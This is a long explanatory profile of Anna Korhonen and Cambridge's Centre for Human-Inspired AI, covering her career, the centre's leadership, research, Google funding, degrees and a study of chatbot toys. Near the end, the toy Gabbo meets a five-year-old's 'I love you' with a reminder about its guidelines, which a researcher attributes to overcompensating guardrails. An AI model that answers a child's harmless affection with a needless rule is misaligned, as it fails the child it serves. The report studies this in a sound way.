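# Anna Korhonen and the Cambridge Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence

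## Who Anna Korhonen is and who runs the centre

Anna Korhonen is Professor of Natural Language Processing at the University of Cambridge and the founding director of its Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA), a research and teaching centre that opened in 2022. Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds systems to analyse and produce human language. Its applications include machine translation and text-mining tools that extract facts from medical papers. Much of the field now works with large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. Korhonen also co-directs the Language Technology Lab (LTL), a Cambridge NLP research group, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), which houses CHIA and two other centres. Since February 2026 she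 has been one of 40 experts on a United Nations scientific panel on AI.

"Human-inspired AI" is CHIA's own label. The centre argues in its *About Us* that AI could help with problems such as poverty, pandemics and natural disasters, but "will need to become more human" first. It means that the people who build AI should draw on what other disciplines know about how humans think, live together and create, and how their brains and bodies work. So the centre wants psychologists, musicians and economists involved alongside computer scientists and engineers. A founding premise of the centre is that AI will serve people better if it borrows from the study of people, but *About Us* offers no evidence for this.

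A related term, human-centred AI, means AI designed around people's needs and values, to support people rather than replace them. AI can be human-inspired without being human-centred. For example, an engineer could use a theory of attention from psychology to keep people scrolling. CHIA aims for AI that is both. In a 2023 University of Cambridge profile, *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, Korhonen pointed to the work of Aleesha Hamid, then a CHIA PhD student, on "eye typing" algorithms, which let people with paralysis or cerebral palsy write by moving their gaze. She also complained that too much AI requires its users to adapt to it.

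### Korhonen's career

Korhonen came to computing through linguistics. The fullest account of her degrees is *Anna Korhonen*, a biography on the website of Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy of scholars. It lists undergraduate linguistics at the University of Helsinki, then an MA in linguistics at the University of Reading, an MPhil (a master's degree) in Computer Speech and Language Processing at Cambridge's Department of Engineering, and a Cambridge PhD in computer science. It dates the PhD to 1968, which is plainly an error. Korhonen submitted the thesis, *Subcategorization acquisition* (2002), in September 2001 as a member of Trinity Hall, a Cambridge college, and the university's Computer Laboratory published it as a technical report the following February. The thesis is about how a computer can learn from text which grammatical patterns each verb takes.

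Accounts of Korhonen's earlier degrees also differ, though less than they first appear to. *User:Anna Korhonen*, Korhonen's own page on the wiki of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body, lists two master's degrees, one in NLP from Cambridge and one in linguistics from Reading, and leaves out the first degree. CHIA's *Anna Korhonen* lists master's degrees in "both Computer Science and Linguistics". "NLP", "Computer Science" and "Computer Speech and Language Processing" are almost certainly three names for one Cambridge course. The source for the Helsinki degree is the Academia Europaea biography, but nothing in Korhonen's own account conflicts with it.

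Academia Europaea also keeps a dated list of Korhonen's posts after her PhD. She worked as a research associate in Cambridge's computer science department from 2001 to 2003, then at the University of Pennsylvania in Philadelphia for 2004 and part of 2005. She next went to the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo on a fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science. She returned to Cambridge in 2005, briefly as a senior research associate and then for nine years as a University Research Fellow of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. That fellowship covered both computer science and linguistics. Cambridge made her Reader in Computational Linguistics, a rank just below professor, in 2014 and Professor of Natural Language Processing in 2017. Her chair is in the Faculty of Modern and Medieval Languages and Linguistics, which is unusual for someone with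 a doctorate in computer science.

Korhonen received most of her professional honours after taking up her chair. She became a fellow of ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, in 2019, and of the ACL in 2023. She sat on the ACL's executive board from 2020 to 2022 and is chair-elect of its European chapter. Academia Europaea elected her to its informatics section in 2025. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, elected her in July 2026, and its *Professor Anna Korhonen FBA* gives her subject as linguistics.

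Korhonen took the second election as support for the centre's approach. In CHIA's *Professor Anna Korhonen elected Fellow of the British Academy* (2026), she called it "especially meaningful" for an AI scientist and said that the questions that will shape AI's future are fundamentally human. Ramit Debnath, the centre's executive director, went further and called the election "a transformative moment for CHIA", but he was congratulating a colleague. The Academy elects individual scholars for their work, so the fellowship is not an assessment of the centre.

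### How CHIA began

The university announced CHIA on 12 July 2022 in *Cambridge research centre puts people at the heart of AI* (2022). CHIA's *Official launch event* (2023) describes a launch ceremony on 8 February 2023, where Korhonen presented the centre's vision to university officials and prospective partners. The exact date of the centre's formal founding does not seem to be public, but Mapping the Arts and Humanities, a national directory of research centres, gives the year as 2022 in *Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA), University of Cambridge*. Academia Europaea lists Korhonen as director from the same year.

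The university's July 2022 announcement, written by Craig Brierley, named two co-directors alongside Korhonen, whose field is language. Per Ola Kristensson is Professor of Interactive Systems Engineering, a field concerned with how people and machines work together. John Suckling, then a director of research and now a professor, works in psychiatric neuroimaging, the use of brain scans to study mental illness.

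It is harder to establish what the two co-directors did in those first years. Brierley quoted Kristensson on close contact with industry, policymakers, non-governmental organisations and civil society, and Suckling on educating students among technical, ethical and industrial experts, but the announcement did not give either of them responsibility for partnerships or teaching. Kristensson later helped with recruitment, advertising two assistant professorships at "our new cross-disciplinary Centre" in a message to a mailing list.

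The centre became part of the ITH in its second year. Cambridge launched the institute on 21 November 2023, joining CHIA to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The first studies the ethics and social effects of AI, and the second studies threats that could end or cripple civilisation, from engineered pandemics to nuclear war. According to the university's account of the launch, these two centres examined what technology does to society, while CHIA developed AI itself. In the same account, Korhonen said the new arrangement would bring the two groups together, and that people trained in the humanities and social sciences should inform work that had mostly belonged to scientists and engineers. The institute is part of Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities, so CHIA now answers to that school.

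Korhonen and CHIA both describe her as a co-founder of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which is fair because she headed one of the three centres that merged to form it. However, she did not run the institute from its first day. At the launch, the university named the philosopher Stephen Cave as director and introduced Korhonen as one of the leadership team in her capacity as head of CHIA. The BBC's *Cambridge University launches Institute for Technology and Humanity* also named Cave as director. Academia Europaea dates Korhonen's co-directorship from 2024, and by May 2026 the institute's *People* page listed her and Cave as co-directors.

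### The leadership in late 2026

Korhonen, Kristensson and Suckling still hold the offices they held in 2022. The other posts have changed a good deal since the April 2024 version of CHIA's *About Us*.

| Person | Field | Office in April 2024 | Office in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Korhonen | Natural language processing | Director | Director |
| Ramit Debnath | Computational social science, climate and sustainability | Steering committee | Executive director |
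| Per Ola Kristensson | Interactive systems engineering | Co-director | Co-director |
| John Suckling | Psychiatric neuroimaging | Co-director | Co-director |
| Jenny Gibson | Psychology and education | Associate director | Co-director |
| Fumiya Iida | Robotics | Associate director | Associate director |
| Mateja Jamnik | Artificial intelligence | Steering committee | Associate director |
| Hatice Gunes | Affective intelligence (machines that read and respond to emotion) and robotics | Steering committee | Associate director |

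One member of the directorate, the child psychiatrist Anna Moore, left between those dates. She was an associate director in 2024 and is now an associate fellow. The 2024 leadership also included a postdoctoral representative and a student representative. In their place, CHIA now has a seven-member early-career committee drawn from groups across the university, but it is unclear whether its members have any say in running the centre.

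The largest change is Debnath's appointment as executive director, which CHIA (2026) announced on 16 March 2026. He had been deputy director, a post that did not exist in the April 2024 line-up. His new post is the only senior one whose duties the centre has set out. Debnath is to lead interdisciplinary projects, build partnerships, promote public engagement, and help the other directors carry out the centre's priorities and run its operations. *New executive role for Ramit Debnath* (2026), published by Gates Cambridge, the scholarship programme that funded him as a student, lists the same duties and adds his own aim of technologies that put "ethics, equity and environmental action" first. He also leads a Cambridge research group on collective intelligence and design, holds visiting posts at Caltech and Stanford, and advises the UK's Department for Work and Pensions on research methods.

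There seems to be no comparable public description of what the director, the three co-directors or the three associate directors do. CHIA credits Korhonen with a central part in shaping its vision, which she presented at the 2023 launch. She presumably sets the direction and Debnath increasingly carries it out, but this is a guess based on two job titles and a press notice. It is also unclear how a co-director differs from an associate director, beyond seniority. Gibson moved from one role to the other, and no announcement appears to explain what changed.

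### Staff and affiliates

CHIA's website lists about a hundred people, most of whom do not work for it. The clearest evidence is the ITH's list of academic staff from May 2026, which included Korhonen, Debnath and a few CHIA teachers but not Kristensson, Gibson, Iida, Jamnik or Gunes. These five hold Cambridge professorships in their own subjects and appear to help lead CHIA in addition to those jobs. Korhonen's chair is also outside CHIA, in the languages faculty.

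The centre has few posts of its own, and they are fairly new. After moving into the ITH, CHIA advertised for two assistant professors and a teaching associate in human-inspired AI. It asked for technical expertise in an area such as machine learning, robotics or language processing, and a record of working with other disciplines. The centre now has two assistant professors. Umang Bhatt works on trustworthy AI, broadly the question of when people have good reason to rely on a system. Ariel Goldstein works on cognitive science and AI, and directs the PhD programme. Goldstein was not on the institute's staff list in May 2026, so was probably appointed after Bhatt.

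Malak Sadek, a teaching associate, directs the MPhil, the centre's master's degree, and Korhonen's title is MPhil co-director. Sadek's field is participatory design, in which the people a system will affect help to design it. Imperial College London gave Sadek's doctoral thesis on the subject an award in June 2026, according to CHIA's *News*. Giulia Occhini and Ulla Petti are also teaching associates, and Petti manages the programme for early-career researchers as well. Fethiye Irmak Dogan is a postdoctoral research associate. The centre's staff list includes job titles but no fields for these three. Elwin Huaman, a research engineer, works with speakers of Quechua, an Indigenous language family of the Andes, on language technology that they can shape themselves.

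In August 2026 Bhatt, an assistant professor at the centre, and co-authors argued in *Science* that evaluators should stop using human-like intelligence as the standard for AI and should look instead at diversity, how well people and AI work together, and effects on society. That argument is compatible with CHIA's idea of "more human" AI only if the phrase means AI that understands and serves people, rather than AI that resembles them.

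CHIA's administration has grown faster than its faculty. The centre listed two administrators in April 2024 and ten in late November 2026, including coordinators for postgraduate teaching, for a laboratory called TRACE and for the UK's team in the international AI olympiad. It also has 18 PhD students.

Everyone else has a looser tie to the centre. Its website lists nearly thirty Cambridge academics, in subjects from music to civil engineering, by their posts elsewhere in the university. It also lists more than twenty other people, most of them associate or affiliated fellows, including the social psychologist Sander van der Linden and the AI evaluation researcher José Hernández-Orallo. An affiliate's study may owe the centre a great deal or very little, so affiliation alone doesn't make it the centre's work. CHIA was careful about this when it announced a report on the safety of AI toys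 in March 2026, crediting "CHIA-affiliated researchers".

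## Korhonen's language research and the centre's agenda

Korhonen was working on language technology two decades before CHIA opened. Her early research was on English verbs, which seems only distantly related to the centre's aim of making AI "more human". Her later work on how LLMs judge text and on languages that AI serves badly is much closer to what the centre now does.

### How a program learns what verbs do

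English verbs differ in what can follow them. "Give" allows both "give her a book" and "give a book to her". "Donate" means nearly the same thing, but people say "donate a book to her" and not "donate her a book". Linguists call each of these patterns a subcategorisation frame. In the 1990s and 2000s, a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, made fewer mistakes if it had a dictionary of each verb's frames and how often each one occurs. Writing such a dictionary by hand was slow, and a dictionary made for one kind of text worked poorly on another, because verbs are used differently in medical papers and in newspapers.

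So researchers wrote programs to infer the frames from text. Such a program parses a large collection of sentences, picks out those with "give" and records what follows the verb. As an invented example, suppose it finds 1,000 of these sentences. In 550, the verb is followed by two noun phrases, as in "give her a book". In 400, it is followed by a noun phrase and then a phrase with "to". The other 50 are spread over a dozen patterns, many of them parsing errors. Dividing by 1,000 gives the two real frames frequencies of 0.55 and 0.40, and discarding patterns below a minimum frequency removes most of the errors.

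This works for common verbs like "give" but not for rarer ones. If "bequeath" appears eight times and never with two noun phrases, either "bequeath her a book" is ungrammatical or eight sentences were too few. The usual fallback was to assume that a rare verb behaves like verbs in general. In her 2002 thesis, Korhonen found that this was a poor guess, because a single verb's frames have little to do with the frames of all verbs combined. Verbs with similar meanings were a much better guide. Her program therefore put each verb into a class by meaning, such as verbs of giving, and combined the verb's own frame frequencies with those typical of the class before applying the cut-off. The frequency of the two-noun pattern with "give" and "lend" would then raise the estimate for "bequeath". The resulting dictionaries were significantly more accurate.

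LLMs have made most of this unnecessary. A model learns what can follow "give" by learning to predict text, so nobody has to supply a list of frames. However, a linguist could look up and correct the entry for "give" in Korhonen's dictionary, whereas an LLM's knowledge of the verb is spread across billions of numerical weights. Using grammar fluently is also different from manipulating it on request. In *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Instructions on Paraphrase Generation* (2025), Vahtola, Hu and colleagues, including Korhonen, asked GPT-4 to rephrase sentences according to specific linguistic rules. When a rule was complicated, GPT-4 often ignored it and made a simple change of wording or syntax instead. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well do better.

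### Reading a preference from inside a model

If it is hard to look up what an LLM has learned, researchers can examine its internal activity as well as its answers. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025), Maiya, Liu, Debnath and Korhonen tried this on LLMs that judge text. Debnath is now CHIA's executive director. They presented the paper at the ACL's main annual conference.

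Developers use LLMs as judges because human raters are slow and expensive. A typical task is to decide which of two summaries is more coherent. The verdicts can be biased in several ways. A model may favour whichever text comes first, or change its mind when someone rewords the question. Forcing the answer into a fixed format can distort it, and so can prejudices that the model absorbed from its training text. An earlier paper by Liu, Korhonen and others had found that LLMs agree better with people when they compare two texts than when they score each one separately, so Maiya and colleagues started from comparisons. Their method works as follows:

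1. Write a prompt containing both summaries and the question, then make two copies. One copy ends by stating that the more coherent summary is Choice 1, the other that it is Choice 2.
2. Run both copies through the model and record its activations at that final "1" or "2". Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes text, hundreds or thousands of them for each word or symbol.
3. Do this for many pairs of summaries. Subtract the average of all the "1" activations from each "1", and likewise for the "2"s. This removes whatever merely reflects the digit.
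4. For each pair, subtract one set of activations from the other. Whatever the two copies share, such as the topic of the summaries, cancels out. The difference, *d*, should mostly reflect which ending fits better with what the model has learned.
5. Compute the probability that Choice 1 is better as σ(*w* · *d*). Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *d*, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

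A classifier this simple is called a linear probe. Maiya and colleagues found its weights in two ways. The supervised method fits them to examples that people have already judged. The unsupervised method uses no human judgements and takes the direction along which the differences vary most, assuming that preference is the largest source of variation left after the subtraction. This doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so someone still has to check.

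They tested 15 models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 123 billion parameters (the weights a model learns in training). The first test was MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers people had compared in pairs. Both kinds of probe scored roughly 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, and did better than asking the model directly. Three more datasets covered the quality of news summaries and short stories, and another three covered common sense, such as picking the more sensible ending to a story.

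On those six, the unsupervised probes beat every form of prompting for all the models except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. The comparison was reasonably fair, since the prompting methods included scores from 1 to 5, an improved scoring method called G-Eval, and comparisons that averaged the model's answers over both orders of the texts. A small model with a probe nearly always beat a much larger model from the same family with only a prompt. The supervised probes, trained on 5,000 human-labelled examples, did better still. At all three sizes of Gemma 2, they also beat fine-tuning, which retrains the model itself on the same examples. Running the probes takes about as much computation as prompting the model with the texts in both orders.

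The unsupervised probes also transferred well. Maiya and colleagues trained probes for the 70-billion-parameter Llama on one dataset and tested them on the other five. The unsupervised probes scored between 0.70 and 0.99, and the choice of training dataset made little difference. The supervised probes dropped as low as 0.58, probably because they had learned patterns specific to one task. On questions designed to trick LLM judges, both kinds of probe got worse, but usually by less than prompting did.

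An appendix to the paper suggests that the model doesn't rely on what the probe finds to reach its verdicts. Maiya and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the activations at every layer of the model and repeated the prompting test on MT-Bench. The score moved by no more than 0.03, though it should have fallen sharply if the model used that direction. The probe evidently finds something that predicts human preferences, which is enough for grading summaries, but it probably doesn't reveal what the model "really thinks", despite the words "latent knowledge" in the title.

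Probes also need access to a model's activations, which companies with closed models generally don't give to outsiders. The experiments covered only choices between two texts. Other research has found that telling a model to act as, for example, a professor can make a probe less reliable. Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to outperform probes once there are enough labelled examples. They also expected probes' advantage over prompting to shrink as models got better at following instructions. All their models date from 2024, so that advantage may be smaller today.

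Another difficulty is deciding what counts as the right answer. MT-Bench used the majority vote of the human judges. A probe fitted to those votes would lose information about how people disagree, which some of Korhonen's other 2025 papers treat as worth keeping. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studied questions about whether one sentence follows from another, where careful readers often differ. Given a few human answers, explanations written by an LLM were about as useful as human explanations for estimating how opinion would divide. *Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extracted the points for and against each option from the reasoning that models write before they answer. This matched people's rankings of the options better than asking the model directly.

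### Languages with little data

Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have too little digital text or speech for the usual training methods to work well. NLP researchers call these low-resource languages. Korhonen leads EQUATE, a project on these languages. She won a five-year, €2.5 million grant from the European Research Council for it, as her faculty announced in *Professor Anna Korhonen awarded ERC Advanced Grant*.

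The project's most ambitious study so far, *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026), is an attempt to measure the problem across 6,003 languages. Korhonen is the last of its 13 authors, the place that usually goes to the senior researcher. The researchers counted the models and datasets for each language on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, every December from 2020 to 2025, then ranked the languages by number of models. Among the top 116, doubling the rank nearly halves the number of models. Further down, it cuts the number by more than two-thirds. Nearly all of the top 116 are official languages of a state or an international body.

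A language with ten times as many speakers as another has, on average, only about twice as many models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. English gained up to 50,000 models in one year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four each. Occhini and colleagues acknowledge that a count of uploads shows where developers put their effort but does not measure the models' quality. When they repeated the analysis using only models that cover a single language, the concentration was even greater.

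Better models may not close the gap between languages by themselves. In *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) compared 13 model versions on 11 datasets and found that a higher overall score did not necessarily mean fairer treatment of different languages. One remedy is to generate training data. In *MURI*, Köksal, Thaler and colleagues (2025), including Korhonen, took texts that people had written in low-resource languages and used machine translation to help generate an instruction that each text could plausibly answer. This produced more than 2 million instruction-answer pairs in 200 languages. Native speakers evaluated the results, but the method needs no human annotators, which makes it cheap and gives speakers little say in what researchers make.

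### Quechua speakers and speech recognition

Elwin Huaman's work at CHIA gives speakers a much larger role. Huaman grew up speaking Quechua in Nuñoa, in southern Peru (Cambridge Language Sciences, *Elwin Huaman*). CHIA profiled him in October 2026, but the most detailed account of the project is *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (Huaman, Gamarra Lafuente and colleagues, 2026), which Korhonen co-wrote.

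About 465,000 people in Peru's Puno region speak this variety of Quechua. Schools there teach almost entirely in Spanish, so most speakers can't read or write their own language, and a chatbot that needs typing is of little use to them. Huaman and colleagues worked on speech recognition instead. In January and February 2026, 396 people volunteered, 151 contributed and 31 completed the whole campaign. Including earlier recordings, the project had 66 usable hours of speech. People had checked the transcripts of 36 of those hours, and omniASR, a large speech model made by Meta, had produced the transcripts of the other 30.

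The researchers then trained a much smaller model, XLS-R, on these recordings. The table gives word error rates, the number of wrong, missing or extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. This measure is harsh for Quechua, which builds long words out of many suffixes, because one wrong suffix makes the whole word count as wrong.

| System | Reading aloud | Spontaneous speech | Radio and social media |
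|---|---|---|---|
| omniASR, unmodified | 26.6% | 11.1% | 23.7% |
| XLS-R, trained on checked transcripts | 2.06% | 13.6% | 35.5% |
| The same, after extra training on Quechua audio without transcripts | 1.19% | 13.6% | 35.0% |
| The same again, plus omniASR's transcripts | 2.11% | 3.15% | 27.4% |

The low error rates probably make the small model look better than it is, because the test recordings came from the same collection as the training recordings. The spontaneous test also lasted only about 16 minutes. In the first two columns, Huaman and colleagues tested omniASR on a different sample, so the comparison is rough. The last column is a better guide to everyday use, and there the small model gets more than a quarter of the words wrong and does worse than omniASR. But it needs only about 2 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with about 30 for omniASR, so it can run on ordinary hardware.

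The researchers seem to decide what to build, in consultation with local partners. Huaman and colleagues worked with a university in Puno and a community group called Illariy Ch'aska to assess what people needed. They then prepared sentences and questions about farming, healthcare and technology. Volunteers chose whether to read, speak, listen or write, and the community led the checking. Huaman and colleagues don't say who made the final choice of speech recognition, or whether the community could have refused it.

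The team also released the recordings under a licence that lets anyone, including a company, use them for any purpose without asking. This helps other developers, but speakers can't control how their recordings are used. Huaman's *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* lists Indigenous data sovereignty, a people's right to govern data about themselves, among the questions for future research.

### Where the nine research themes come from

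CHIA organises its research under nine themes, each described briefly in CHIA's *Research*. The descriptions don't include who proposed a theme or when. The only way to trace a theme to Korhonen is to compare it with her papers and with her colleagues' fields, so every link in this table is an inference.

| Theme | Link to Korhonen or the LTL | Colleagues in related fields |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals of Human-Inspired AI | Partial: includes speech and language processing | Iida (robotics) |
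| Responsible AI | Partial: bias, interpretability and gaps between languages | Bhatt (trustworthy AI) |
| Social and Interactive AI | Partial: mostly about chatbots and voice assistants | Kristensson (interaction design), Gunes (emotion and robotics) |
| Cognitive AI | None found | Jamnik (human-like computing), Goldstein (cognitive science) |
| AI for Health | Partial: medical text | Suckling (psychiatry) |
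| Creative AI | None found | Peter Harrison and David Trippett (music) |
| AI for Sustainability | None found | Debnath (climate) |
| AI for Education | None found | Gibson (psychology and education) |
| AI for Global Development | Strong: EQUATE and the Quechua work | Anna Barford (business and poverty) |

Global Development is by far the part of the centre's agenda most closely connected to Korhonen's language research. Its description mentions linguistic diversity, local capacity and inequality in AI research, all of which EQUATE also addresses. People and funding also link the two. CHIA (2026) places EQUATE in the LTL, under Korhonen, and EQUATE's grant partly funded the Quechua research by Huaman, a CHIA staff member. Two of CHIA's teaching associates, Occhini and Petti, co-wrote the EQUATE study. According to CHIA, Korhonen also gave the closing keynote at EMNLP 2026, a major NLP conference,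 on how language AI could start from the needs of language communities.

Korhonen's research is only partly linked to some of the centre's other themes, such as AI for Health. In *Can Rule-Based Insights Enhance LLMs for Radiology Report Classification?* (2024), Fytas, Breger and colleagues, with Korhonen as last author, combined hand-written rules with an LLM to sort chest X-ray reports and got better results than with either alone. This work fits the health theme, but the theme also covers diagnosis from sensors and the management of illness, which more likely came from Suckling or another medical colleague. Similarly, almost any AI centre that opened in 2022 would have had something on chatbots and responsibility, whoever ran it.

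Cognitive AI almost certainly owes more to Jamnik. CHIA describes the theme as "human-like computing" and mentions tutoring and personalised healthcare as uses. Jamnik uses the same phrase for her research, which she applies to tutoring and personalised medicine. The creativity, sustainability and education themes have no match this close, but each clearly fits the work of colleagues in the table rather than Korhonen's research.

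Korhonen's research therefore shaped the Global Development theme and plausibly shaped the four themes with partial links, but there is no visible evidence that it shaped the other four. As director, she could still have backed a theme on music or climate without having published on either. Her verb research left no direct trace in any of the nine themes, although using what linguists know about meaning to improve a program is a fair early example of what CHIA calls human-inspired AI.

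The centre may in turn have influenced Korhonen's research. The four-stage process in the Quechua project draws partly on *COACT*, a guide by Petti, Claus and colleagues to building language AI with communities. Its authors include LTL researchers, Korhonen, and Sadek, the participatory design specialist who directs CHIA's master's degree.

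## Funding, degrees and projects under Korhonen

The European Research Council's grant pays for Korhonen's own project on low-resource languages. Google was CHIA's first funding partner. The University of Cambridge announced the deal on 17 October 2023, fifteen months after announcing the centre.

### Google's grant

Under the deal, Google signed a multi-year research agreement with the university as a whole and gave CHIA a grant. The agreement was meant to bring Google and Cambridge researchers together on subjects such as climate, sustainability, and AI ethics and safety. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge and Google partner to facilitate AI research* calls the grant "unrestricted". The grant supported work on responsible AI, human-centred robotics, human-machine interaction, healthcare, economic sustainability and climate change, and funded PhD students from underrepresented groups.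 Jessica Montgomery, who directs the university's AI programme, ai@cam, said the research agreement would support work across Cambridge, although the ITPro article that quotes her, *Google and the University of Cambridge deal looks to pioneer responsible AI*, presents CHIA as Google's partner in that agreement too.

One beneficiary was Aleesha Hamid, the student working on eye typing, whom CHIA described as "Google-funded". Hamid was formally an engineering student because CHIA didn't yet have its own PhD. Hamid also wrote about the research on Google's website, which was good publicity for the company.

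Korhonen's documented part in the deal is a statement she made as director. She said that Google had been "with us from the start of our journey", which suggests that its support began before the announcement. She also said that such partnerships would remain vital to human-inspired AI. The university credited Zoubin Ghahramani, who was both a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind and a Cambridge professor, with leading the expanded partnership. The announcement didn't explain how the university handled his two roles.

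Google's funding raises a concern because the company sells AI and so has a stake in what researchers conclude about responsible AI. Even without interference from Google, researchers who hope for more money may avoid awkward questions. *Google plans to invest in research at Cambridge*, a report in the student newspaper Varsity on an earlier round of funding, pointed out that Google could profit from the privacy research it was paying for. When Varsity covered the CHIA grant, it mentioned a recent protest against OpenAI at the Cambridge Union but reported no objections to Google's money.

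An unrestricted grant protects against the most direct kind of influence, because the funder doesn't choose the projects or make payment depend on the results. CHIA could in principle spend Google's money on a study that criticises Google. However, the centre may still want the grant renewed, and a young centre with one named funder has more reason to worry about that than an older centre with many funders. There seems to be no public evidence that Google has influenced any CHIA study. But the size of the grant, its end date and any rights Google has to see research before publication don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't judge how much the centre depends on the company.

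It is also unclear whether the funding continues, as CHIA doesn't appear to have announced a renewal or an end. In *Get Involved*, CHIA invites companies and donors to support it and mentions a corporate programme, but names no current funder.

Most of the other money with a known source goes to particular projects, including the two described below. A partial exception is the pair of assistant professorships that CHIA (2024) advertised in July 2024, with Korhonen and Kristensson as the contacts. The advertised salary was £45,585 to £57,696 a year, with funds available for four years "in the first instance", but the source of the funds wasn't given. At those rates, the two salaries alone would cost roughly £365,000 to £460,000 over the four years. Someone who started in 2025 would have funding until about 2029, so CHIA will need to find more money fairly soon.

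### The MPhil and the PhD

CHIA created the two posts to lead its new degrees, an MPhil and a PhD in Human-Inspired AI. The first students arrived in October 2025 and a second cohort in October 2026.

The MPhil takes nine months full-time or 21 months part-time. All students take an introduction to human-inspired AI, with eight hours of teaching, and four electives with at least four hours each. The University of Cambridge lists a total of 24 hours of taught classes, plus 20 hours of student-led seminars and ten hours of supervision. It describes the course as equal parts teaching and research. Each of the five modules counts for 10% of the mark, and a dissertation of up to 15,000 words counts for the other 50%.

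Students combine technical and human-centred subjects mostly through their choice of electives. Skills modules cover technical and computational methods, and specialist modules cover particular areas of AI. Examples from CHIA include data science, conversational AI, algorithms for human-AI collaboration, AI and neuroscience, and AI for human wellbeing. At admission, the university decides which students need "conversion training" in the technical side of AI, and those students must take two skills modules.

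For example, a historian with little programming experience would take the introduction, which is the only module all students share, plus two skills modules and two specialist modules. That might mean only eight hours of technical teaching in class, which is enough to follow a technical argument and run a simple experiment but not to become a machine-learning engineer. A computer scientist could skip the skills modules and take four specialist ones. The published rules don't require any of these to be in the humanities or social sciences, so a student who chose electives such as conversational AI and algorithms for collaboration could stay close to computing for most of the course.

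CHIA's *PhD in Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* takes up to four years full-time or seven part-time, and ends with a thesis of up to 60,000 words. The University of Cambridge normally expects applicants to have a master's degree with Distinction, though it will consider a lower grade from someone with exceptional relevant experience. Each student must have a supervisor from a list of 11 people, including Korhonen, and can propose a co-supervisor from another field, such as music, geography or animal cognition. Students can sit in on MPhil modules if their supervisor agrees. After the first year, they must pass a review based on a report of up to 8,000 words and an oral examination, though University rules allow part-time students two years.

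CHIA gave no head count for its first cohort but said it came from "more than 16 countries", which implies at least 17 or so students across the MPhil and PhD. The 18 PhD students on its website in late November 2026 are probably from both years, but the number of MPhil students is harder to establish. There is little to judge the degrees by except their design, because the first full-time MPhil students have only just finished and no PhD student from the programme is likely to graduate before 2028.

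Korhonen was director when CHIA planned the degrees and recruited for them, and she now co-directs the MPhil and supervises PhD students. Of the things she helped build at the centre, her role in the degrees is the best documented. Her part in designing the courses is unclear, because Sadek and Goldstein direct them and no public account seems to explain who wrote the curriculum.

CHIA also does some teaching outside the university's degrees. It helped train the UK team for the 2026 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence in Kazakhstan, where the team won two gold and two bronze medals, according to CHIA.

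### AI toys and children under five

In March 2026, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson published a report on soft toys with built-in chatbots. Gibson is one of CHIA's co-directors, but she and Goodacre did the work at another Cambridge centre, PEDAL, which is part of the Faculty of Education and studies play. The Childhood Trust, a child poverty charity, commissioned the study, and the KPMG Foundation and Ethos Foundation paid for it. CHIA hosted a talk by Goodacre on some preliminary results (CHIA's *Fear of the unknown*). Neither the university's account nor CHIA's mentions Korhonen.

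According to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, over a year the researchers surveyed people who work with young children, then held focus groups and workshops with some of them and 19 leaders of children's charities. They also filmed 14 children at children's centres in London playing with Gabbo, a toy made by Curio Interactive. Afterwards they interviewed each child and a parent, and had the children draw to help them talk.

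Gabbo often handled feelings badly. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it answered with a "friendly reminder" to keep to its guidelines. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", it misheard, called itself "a happy little bot" and changed the subject. It was also poor at pretend play, and told a child who offered it an imaginary present that it couldn't open the present. It sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's, which made it hard for families to play together. Several children grew visibly frustrated.

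Most parents and educators nevertheless thought such toys could help children learn to communicate. In the survey, 69% of early years workers said their sector needed more guidance, and nearly half didn't know where to find reliable information on AI safety for young children. A related preprint, *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, found that people in the sector could accept the toys for language learning but not for friendship. They also worried that only richer families could afford any benefits.

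A study of fourteen children and one toy is enough to show that these failures happen, but not how often they happen across the market. The sessions also recorded the children's first encounter with the toy, so they can't show how months of use would affect a child's development. Some children hugged Gabbo or said they loved it, but children do this with ordinary teddy bears too, and Goodacre accepted that it might simply be imagination. The researchers kept the study small so they could watch the play closely, which was reasonable for a first look at the subject.

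Better technology could fix some of the problems; a newer toy might hear "I'm sad" correctly. Gibson told Dezeen (*AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns*, 2026) that the reply to "I love you" was perhaps due to guardrails overcompensating. Gibson suggested that the toy instead say that this was sweet, explain that it was only a toy without feelings like the child's, and offer a hug, but wanted to test even this reply with families first. Attachment is a different problem, because a toy that listens well and responds warmly may be easier to mistake for a friend.

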